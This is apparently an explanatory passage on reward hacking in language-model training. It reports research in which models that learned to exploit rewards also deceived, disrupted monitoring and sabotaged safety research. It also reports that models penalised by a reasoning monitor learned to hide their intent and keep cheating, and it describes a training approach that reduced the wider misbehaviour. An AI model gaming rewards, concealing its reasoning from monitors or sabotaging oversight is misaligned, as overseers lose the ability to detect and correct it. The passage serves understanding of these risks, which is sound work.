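Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research outside the exploited task. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. The theory of optimal policies does not predict such an effect, because it covers only the situations in which the agent collects the reward.

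OpenAI researchers found that when training penalizes a model for cheating that a monitor detects in its written reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. The monitor, like the main reward, is a proxy. If cheating still earns the main reward, the model gets the highest total reward by cheating without writing it down. Making the tests harder to exploit reduces cheating but rarely eliminates it.

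Anthropic had more success with an approach that leaves the reward unchanged. During training, the developers tell the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns the exploits but is much less likely to develop the wider misbehaviour, perhaps because it was doing as it was told. Researchers have since found gaps in this protection, and Rogero describes the reasons it works as poorly understood.
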